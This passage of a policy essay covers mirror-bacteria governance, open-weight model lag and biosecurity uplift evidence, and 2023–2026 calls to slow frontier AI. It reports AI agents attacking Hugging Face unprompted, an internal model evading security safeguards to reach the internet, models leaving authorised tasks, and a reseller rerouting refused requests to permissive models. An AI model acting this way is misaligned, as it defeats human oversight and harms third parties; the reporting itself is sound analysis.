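WHO described the possible harm as catastrophic in February 2026 but did not call for a ban of its own. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which like WHO can only advise, used *Mirror Life* to call for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism.

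In July 2026, the United States Government banned funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and a footnote to the ban lists the creation of mirror organisms as an example. This turned part of the scientists' request into a funding condition about nineteen months after they made it, when no laboratory was close to breaking it, though privately funded work remains legal.

At the most recent large meeting, held in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026, participants discussed recommendations for governments, but the hosts from the National University of Singapore acknowledge that there is still no binding worldwide ban. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared an immediate moratorium. He called it "a simple ask" to promise not to do research that would lead directly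 to mirror life.

Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe, which has tested possible futures with scientists and officials, told Ireland that many of them at first thought self-regulation might be enough. After working through scenarios in which the technology spread or political tension drove a search for new weapons, many of the experts found existing controls insufficient. RAND chose the scenarios, so the experts' reaction is not independent evidence of the danger, but it does suggest that their confidence in self-regulation depended on assuming conditions would stay favourable.

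### The laboratories that make mirror molecules

No researcher can build a mirror bacterium today, including those who have not endorsed the call, and its authors believe that nobody is currently trying. Cooperation matters most from the chemists and biologists who make ever larger mirror molecules for other reasons, because their methods could eventually help someone build a mirror cell.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou is the best known of them. His publication list there includes papers on mirror-image enzymes that work on mirror DNA and RNA, and on a way to sequence mirror proteins. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*, he is also working on a mirror-image ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins more cheaply than chemists can.

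Zhu (2025) replied to the 38 authors in a September *Nature* article, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* He placed mirror-image life "on the distant horizon" and wanted a rational debate about the benefits as well as the risks. He thinks the field could produce new drugs and perhaps enzymes that break down plastic. He also warned that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become lasting pollutants.

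This is not a dispute between China and the West. Three of the original article's 38 authors work in China, and the article cites the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines as an inspiration. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, shares some of Zhu's concerns. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes him as saying, "We should not restrict research too early."

Hardly anyone defends building mirror bacteria, but researchers disagree about how early to stop the work leading to them. BBC Science Focus quotes John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, one of the 38, as saying that "pretty much everyone" thinks building them is a very bad idea.

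| Possible place to stop | Who would stop there | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A living mirror organism | Nearly everyone | By then the methods for making one would already exist |
| Research that aims to create one | Adamala and colleagues, Fady | A laboratory can do much of the same work with another aim |
| A complete mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Authorities would need to know what laboratories are making |
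| A mirror ribosome | Fady, and some of the scientists WHO consulted | It could make useful drugs cheaper |
| Single mirror molecules | None of these groups | Patients already benefit from them |

Fady said he could accept mirror ribosomes if their makers never put one into an organism or a synthetic cell. That compromise would protect the drug research, but it depends on a promise that would be easier to break once the ribosome existed. The Singapore authors suggest watching research more closely as it combines more of the abilities a mirror organism would need. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, preferred a few clear, narrow limits to a sweeping framework, according to the foundation's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Such limits would be easier to enforce because researchers would know in advance what they must not do, whereas gradually closer scrutiny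 leaves each country to decide how much is enough.

### The objection that the danger is speculative

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so every claim about its behaviour is inferred from molecules and ordinary bacteria. Ornes notes that some scientists doubt anyone could make one soon. Others doubt that it would be so dangerous. Certain sugars that help immune systems tell their own cells from foreign ones already differ in handedness between species, so immune systems may cope with reversed shapes better than the authors feared. According to the Russian-language news site kz24.news, British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules could help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting cells.

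Supporters of the call reply that the worst outcome would be irreversible and the benefits of the organism are small. One of the 38, the plant scientist Jonathan Jones, told Hunt that the risk of something bad happening was low but the consequences would be "really awful". McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, similarly concede that the risks are uncertain and think it best not to find out. This kind of argument could be used against almost any new technology, because one can imagine a catastrophe from most of them. It is more persuasive here because supporters describe a specific mechanism and little would be lost by giving up the organism.

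Researchers can also test parts of the argument without building anything alive, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Fady's centre has published simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium, and has listed further low-risk experiments. He thinks immune recognition should be checked next. If immune cells reacted strongly to mirror molecules, the case for a ban would weaken considerably, so sceptics have as much reason as anyone to want these experiments.

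Zhu and Klussmann's worry that restrictions would stop useful chemistry is less serious for what the 38 authors proposed. They recommended no new limits on research into mirror proteins and nucleic acids that isn't aimed at making a mirror bacterium, and they wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue. Chemists can already make mirror drugs without a living cell, and WHO expects that better chemical methods could meet medical demand. The worry is much more serious for a ban on mirror ribosomes, because such a ban might delay cheaper medicines to prevent an organism that may never be feasible. But a ban on the organism alone would do little if laboratories had already developed everything needed to make it.

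### What favours restraint, and what could weaken it

Conditions for a pledge not to build mirror bacteria are unusually good. Few groups have the necessary skills, and any attempt would be expensive for many years. Most of the money would have to come from funders, several of which have already refused. Apart from the fame of being first, the rewards are also distant and doubtful. He Jiankui could hope for fame within two years from a cheap experiment, while someone trying to build a mirror bacterium might spend a career on it and fail.

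Mirror bacteria would also endanger whoever made them. A government that released them as a weapon could not keep them away from its own people and crops. Even a secret weapons programme like Biopreparat would therefore have a reason to hold back, which no scientists' letter could have given it. But the danger deters only people who believe in it, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

Restraint would have to be nearly perfect, because one escape might be enough to cause disaster. Suppose five groups could someday build a mirror bacterium and each decides independently. To keep the chance that any of them builds one within 30 years below 10%, each group's yearly chance would have to stay below about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. In July 2026, RAND therefore proposed a strategy to ensure that nobody creates mirror life anywhere, according to kz24.news.

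The number of groups capable of this work will probably grow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that further progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, and so open it to more people. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins more efficiently than in 2024. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. SpudCell is not alive in the usual sense, and the 38 authors had explicitly defended much research of this type. But it shows how research unrelated to mirror life can make mirror life easier to build.

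AI could shorten the wait further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful model, which did not yet exist, could greatly reduce the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. This is a forecast, and AI-designed molecules would still need years of difficult laboratory work. But easier design would remove some of what now discourages people. *The Economist* has proposed limits on AI systems that might help with such projects.

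Controls on materials might restrain the research for longer than its high cost does. Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. Ordinary biology has little use for these, so a large order should be easier to notice than one for normal DNA, and honest customers could explain its purpose. Monitoring would be easiest to introduce now, while few laboratories need the materials. If mirror drugs succeed, suppliers will have many more customers and a suspicious order will be harder to spot.

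## What open-weight models and cheap APIs give to people outside a pledge

Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so it makes little difference who has joined the call against building one. But anyone with an internet connection can rent a very capable AI model or download one that is nearly as good. People often conclude from this that pledges can't restrain AI research or biology done with AI. That conclusion depends on how close non-signatories' tools are to the best ones, and on how much a model helps someone who lacks a laboratory, materials or training.

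### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had measured a three-month lag in October 2025.

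*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it attempted without help, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn", so its figures don't show how far open-weight models lag in biology.

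The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's general ability similar to that of a closed model six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and put the lag at only 3.4 months, although GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists some later results.

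| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | about 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
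| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 |

The autumn figures are longer, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened.

The true lag may be longer than most of these numbers suggest, because developers can train on public test questions, knowingly or not. On a well-known public set of software problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On an unpublished CAISI test, the scores were 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis that compares public and private tests more broadly, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside companies, whose copies may perform worse than the original.

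A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months in general ability. If every closed developer refused to help with some dangerous task, the refusal might delay that help by about half a year, or longer if open-weight developers held back too. A model that trails can still be good enough for the work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that companies buy closed models for.

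### The price of a given ability

Open-weight models also make a given level of ability much cheaper. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

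Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, so a cheap model that needs more tokens saves less than its listed price suggests. V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token but only 45 times cheaper per task, so it probably used more tokens. GLM-5.2 seems to have used fewer than Opus 4.6. The cost comparison also leaves out tasks that the cheaper model couldn't reliably solve. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than an older closed model that had never been among the best at hacking. AISI used advertised prices but ran the open models on other companies' servers, so the real costs may differ.

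Low prices matter most when the work happens entirely on a computer. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A biologist who gets cheap advice from a model still has to pay for a laboratory, equipment and materials.

### Refusals, bans and resellers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers (programs that check requests and answers in real time), reviews past activity, restricts access and pays outsiders who report weaknesses. It also doesn't offer its service in some countries. The table lists such measures and what remains of each after a model is downloaded.

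| Restraint | Through an API | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works for most users | The new owner can undo it |
| Classifiers | The developer runs and updates them | The new owner decides whether to use any |
| Identity checks and regional blocks | Possible, though resellers get round them | None, because copies pass freely from person to person |
| Monitoring | Can reveal a pattern over weeks | None on a private machine |
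| Bans | Cut off an account | No effect |
| Leaving out dangerous training data | Works | Works until somebody adds the data by fine-tuning |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. They banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network behind them, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer had also set it up to send questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

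Another researcher, who was working on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use its weakest ones, which Anthropic believes gave only limited help with planning and data analysis. A customer of a different reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one. Two projects on toxins and venoms also went ahead largely unblocked because the results might be medicines.

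Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It withheld their names and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. It also sells hosted models, so it benefits from the idea that dangerous abilities need a host. Still, the bird flu case is good evidence that a classifier can reduce the quality of the help given to someone who has got past a regional block.

The reseller's rerouting has the same effect as a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, except that the reseller's software looked for a more permissive supplier automatically. The value of one company's safeguards therefore depends partly on how capable the best permissive model is.

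### What open-weight developers disclose

Most open-weight developers say little about whether they have tested their models for dangerous biological abilities. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, seven outside experts graded nine companies. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Europe's leading developer, Mistral, all received an F for risk assessment, which includes tests of dangerous abilities. Meta got a D+, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got only a C+.

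Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The index doesn't cover Moonshot or Xiaomi, and it relies partly on a survey that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer. Companies may also run tests that they never publish. Meta, for example, has said that it ran a trial of whether Llama 4 helped novices with biology, but it gave no results.

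Z.ai reported no results on safeguards when it released GLM-5.2, so CAISI ran its own tests. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The tests used only prompts, so they probably understate how easily someone could misuse a downloaded copy.

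### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers define uplift as how much better people perform a task with an AI system than a control group does without one. The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

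The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks. The tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the stages separate. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

On the main measure, completing all three central tasks, 4 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean that AI made people worse. On a cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps as well.

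After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little.

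Suppose such a factor applied to the five outside groups in the worked example, each with a 10% chance of doing the work in a given year. An uplift of 1.4 would raise that chance to 14%. The yearly chance that at least one group goes ahead would rise from 41% to 53%, and the average wait would fall from 2.4 years to 1.9. With an uplift of 2.62, the average wait would be 1.3 years. These figures are only illustrations, because the trial measured students in a laboratory that somebody else had paid for, and a capable group might gain more or less than they did.

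The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect it was designed to find. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Actual success rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it does not prove that AI gives novices no help.

The trial is also out of date. Most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no comparable trial has yet tested the many stronger models that have followed. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026 for anyone to download, scored 151.6 to GPT-5's 150, a difference within the margin of error. The index does not measure help in a biology laboratory. But since the trial's models had no classifiers, its results probably give a fair idea of what a downloadable model could do for a novice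 in early 2026.

### Question tests and experienced users

AI looks far more useful in written tests. By 2025 leading models answered difficult questions about virology and laboratory problems better than experts did. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it. Those with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but they did worse than the models alone.

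That last result may help explain the laboratory trial. A novice doesn't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often made mistakes on tasks that required analysing DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what careful hand movements look like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

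Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that unwritten laboratory skill is a strong barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb, and they argue that models can put into words much of what a determined person needs. Three models from 2024, including one that Meta had released for download, gave them accurate guidance on producing a virus. They did not test this guidance in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues watched 77 students try similar work with newer models, and most failed, but the students had eight weeks and no particular reason to persist. Brent and McKelvey worry that someone with a year and a strong motive might get further.

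People with training may gain more than novices. In a 2026 trial of Anthropic's models with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning exercises, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was judged fully workable, and writing a plan is much easier than getting a result in the lab. The laboratory trials published so far have used novices, although experienced people are closer to being able to do dangerous work and can spot more of a model's mistakes.

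Developers have become less sure that their models are harmless. The online essay *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that a review by researchers from several institutions found no immediate risk in December 2024, and that OpenAI had reversed its own similar assessment by April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections as a precaution. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its 2025 models had been well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer say this confidently about its current models.

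*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon, or will within two or three years. Because the figure combines present and future risk, it doesn't show how many see a danger today. But if open-weight models keep to their usual lag behind closed ones, models as strong as the ones Anthropic is unsure about could be free to download during 2027.

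### Why the same model is worth more to some people

A model that is free to download is of limited use to someone without the hardware to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on powerful data-centre processors, which few individuals own. According to Epoch AI, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year, so a person with a good home computer is further behind than a company with a data centre. People without the hardware can instead rent time on a hosted copy of an open model. The host can refuse a customer, but many businesses offer the same models, so such refusals restrict access only weakly at best.

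Training a model takes far more computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. Its rather speculative estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and scored only slightly higher on the index, is more than ten times as large. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance seems to be falling quickly, but it is still more than an ordinary university department has.

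In biology, people outside a pledge differ more in their laboratories, materials and skills than in their computing tools. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory, materials and an hourly wage, and nearly everyone still failed to finish. Somebody working alone would first have to find the laboratory, materials and money, and would probably need to order DNA from a supplier who might ask questions. A government institute already has these resources and can use a model to save staff time, but a novice with the same model still can't do the work.

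In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between lowering the barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm, meaning the most harm a sophisticated group could do. Lower barriers increase the number of possible non-signatories. A higher ceiling makes the few existing ones more dangerous, and we learn little about them from a pledge or a trial with students. The Forum also warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may learn to operate specialised biological software for people who lack the training.

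Language seems to be less of an obstacle than it was, at least for Chinese speakers. In one of Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons, someone in China used Claude to write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages in Chinese. Hong and colleagues admitted only people with adequate English, so their trial can't show how much a novice would gain from using a model in another language, including one with little scientific writing to train on.

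### The arguments over openness

One argument for openness is that it helps science. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records abroad, and a laboratory can adapt one to its field and rely on it staying the same. An API provider can change or withdraw a model mid-project. For a university in a poorer country, the difference between $0.28 and $12.50 a task may determine whether it can afford to use AI at all. Regional blocks also shut out people doing nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

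Outside scrutiny is another good argument for releasing weights. Researchers can study a model in much more depth when they have its weights than when it is closed and they see only what the developer allows. AISI relies on open models for some of its safety research, and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai for permission.

Supporters also say that openness helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He points out that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital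 takes much longer to change its defences. He wants companies not to release dangerous abilities openly.

Delangue's argument is strongest for software, because a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it, sometimes within days. Papadatos is right that many defenders are slow, but open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders a few months to prepare. The argument is much harder to apply to biology. Half a year is not enough to stockpile treatments or improve the ventilation of public buildings, and the human immune system can't be updated like software. A sensible rule might therefore allow more openness for a model that is good at hacking than for one that could help start a pandemic.

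The main objection to releasing a dangerous model is that nobody can recall the copies if a later test reveals the danger. This is a reason to test models before release, but a weak reason to keep them all closed, since most pose no such danger. Judging by their published documents, several leading open-weight developers do little testing before release.

An agreement on releasing open-weight models would need few signatories, because only a handful of companies can release one near the frontier, even though millions of people can use it. Those companies don't always choose to release weights. Meta offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only through an API, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus, although both had published weights before. However, the unilateralist's curse applies here too, since a single company that disagreed could still supply everybody. Governments have done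 little to change this. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones so far, according to The Next Web.

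## Calls to slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Like an agreement on open-weight releases, an agreement to slow frontier AI would need only a handful of companies to sign. People have been asking those companies to slow down since March 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 some of their own chief executives were too. But most of these appeals are for somebody else to act. The table separates these requests from what the signatories promised to do themselves.

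| Date | Who signed or wrote | Request to others | Own promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Researchers, executives and members of the public | All AI laboratories should stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should impose a moratorium if they refuse | Nothing specific |
| May 2024 | 16 AI companies, for a summit in Seoul | None | To publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they cannot keep within set limits |
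| October 2025 | Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Nothing specific |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies | Tools for slowing automated AI research | Nothing specific |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Companies and governments should agree on limits | To let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic |
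| 30 November 2026 | Amodei again | Congress should pass a law with a speed limit | A 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next |
| 30 November 2026 | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Common standards, and limits on how far AI may surpass people | To publish one measure of their models' ability |

### From the pause letter to the employees' letter

The Future of Life Institute organised the letter of March 2023. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory stopped training, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

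Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra months. Models could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their dangers then to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He has a point about laboratory research, but the biologists of 1974 used their pause mainly to write rules, and governments could have written rules for AI in 2023 without better models to study.

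In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They proposed no specific action, which probably made the statement easier to sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that leading figures from both the United States and China signed it.

In the Seoul commitments, 16 companies, including the Chinese company Z.ai, pledged to limit their own work. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. But Z.ai and Mistral still had none in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Having a Chinese signatory mattered less than it seemed, because nobody could make Z.ai publish a framework, even though that was the easiest part of the promise to check.

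Anthropic had gone further in its own framework, promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is understandable for a single company, but it would make a poor rule for the industry, because the leading companies are usually within a few months of one another and so none would have to pause.

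The next two appeals contained no such promises. The statement of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made a more modest request for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Leicht and Singer (2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*), such tools would let a company prove to its rivals that it was keeping its word.

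### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's swarm of agents had carried out without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet.

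His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees had, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which did not require it to slow down.

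The second step may conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also suggests checkpoints, where a company whose model reached a certain level of ability would have to show that the model was safe before going further. This is more precise than the 2015 conditions for germline editing, if someone other than the company judges the evidence.

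According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Altman answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and supported the idea of independent evaluators. Musk also backed the call. Leicht was more cautious. The industry had not yet agreed whether pacing meant limiting what models could do or how much computing power went into new ones, and he thought the risk would be almost as great as before if a single major developer stayed out.

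In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked instead for a law that would slow progress at the frontier and require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by making a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it for research on more capable successors. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, with safety research exempt.

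Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the waits proposed for the law would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

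The software developer Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, is more favourable. He thinks a 14-day wait would be enough to stop a runaway loop in which each model immediately starts work on the next without review. That is a reasonable defence of the wait as a form of oversight if people use the time to study the model, but the wait would hardly slow progress.

Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They want evolving limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company crosses each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. Reece concludes that Amodei worries mainly about how fast AI improves, and the OpenAI executives about how far it gets ahead of people. Each company could therefore stay within its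 own limits while exceeding the other's.

Some critics object to the strategy behind such promises. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to the front makes its rivals race as well. Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company, worries instead about regulation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thinks Amodei ignores the question of who would restrain the regulators, and that established companies would write rules to keep newcomers out.

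### The pauses of 2026

AI companies held back some work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first of the company's pauses. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its own models broke into outside organisations during tests.

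In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* attributes the pause to an internal model that got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Altman said the slowdown had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

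Anthropic's delay in November was different, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do the company much harm, although other news may also have moved the price.

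OpenAI and Anthropic each paused to fix a problem of its own, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. In the moratorium on bird flu research, by contrast, competing groups stopped together. Google had no such pause and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The pauses allowed weeks of safety work on particular models, but there is little sign that they slowed frontier AI development as a whole.

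### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Pledges in biology have lasted longest when a government turned them into rules, and Amodei was asking for the same thing for AI. President Trump refused, according to AP's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time either. On 29 September Trump did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, which is close to Amodei's first step, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

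China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflected fear of American attempts to hold back China's economy, and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see similar dangers in their own models. There was already some sign of concern in June, when Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that the world faced growing risks of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

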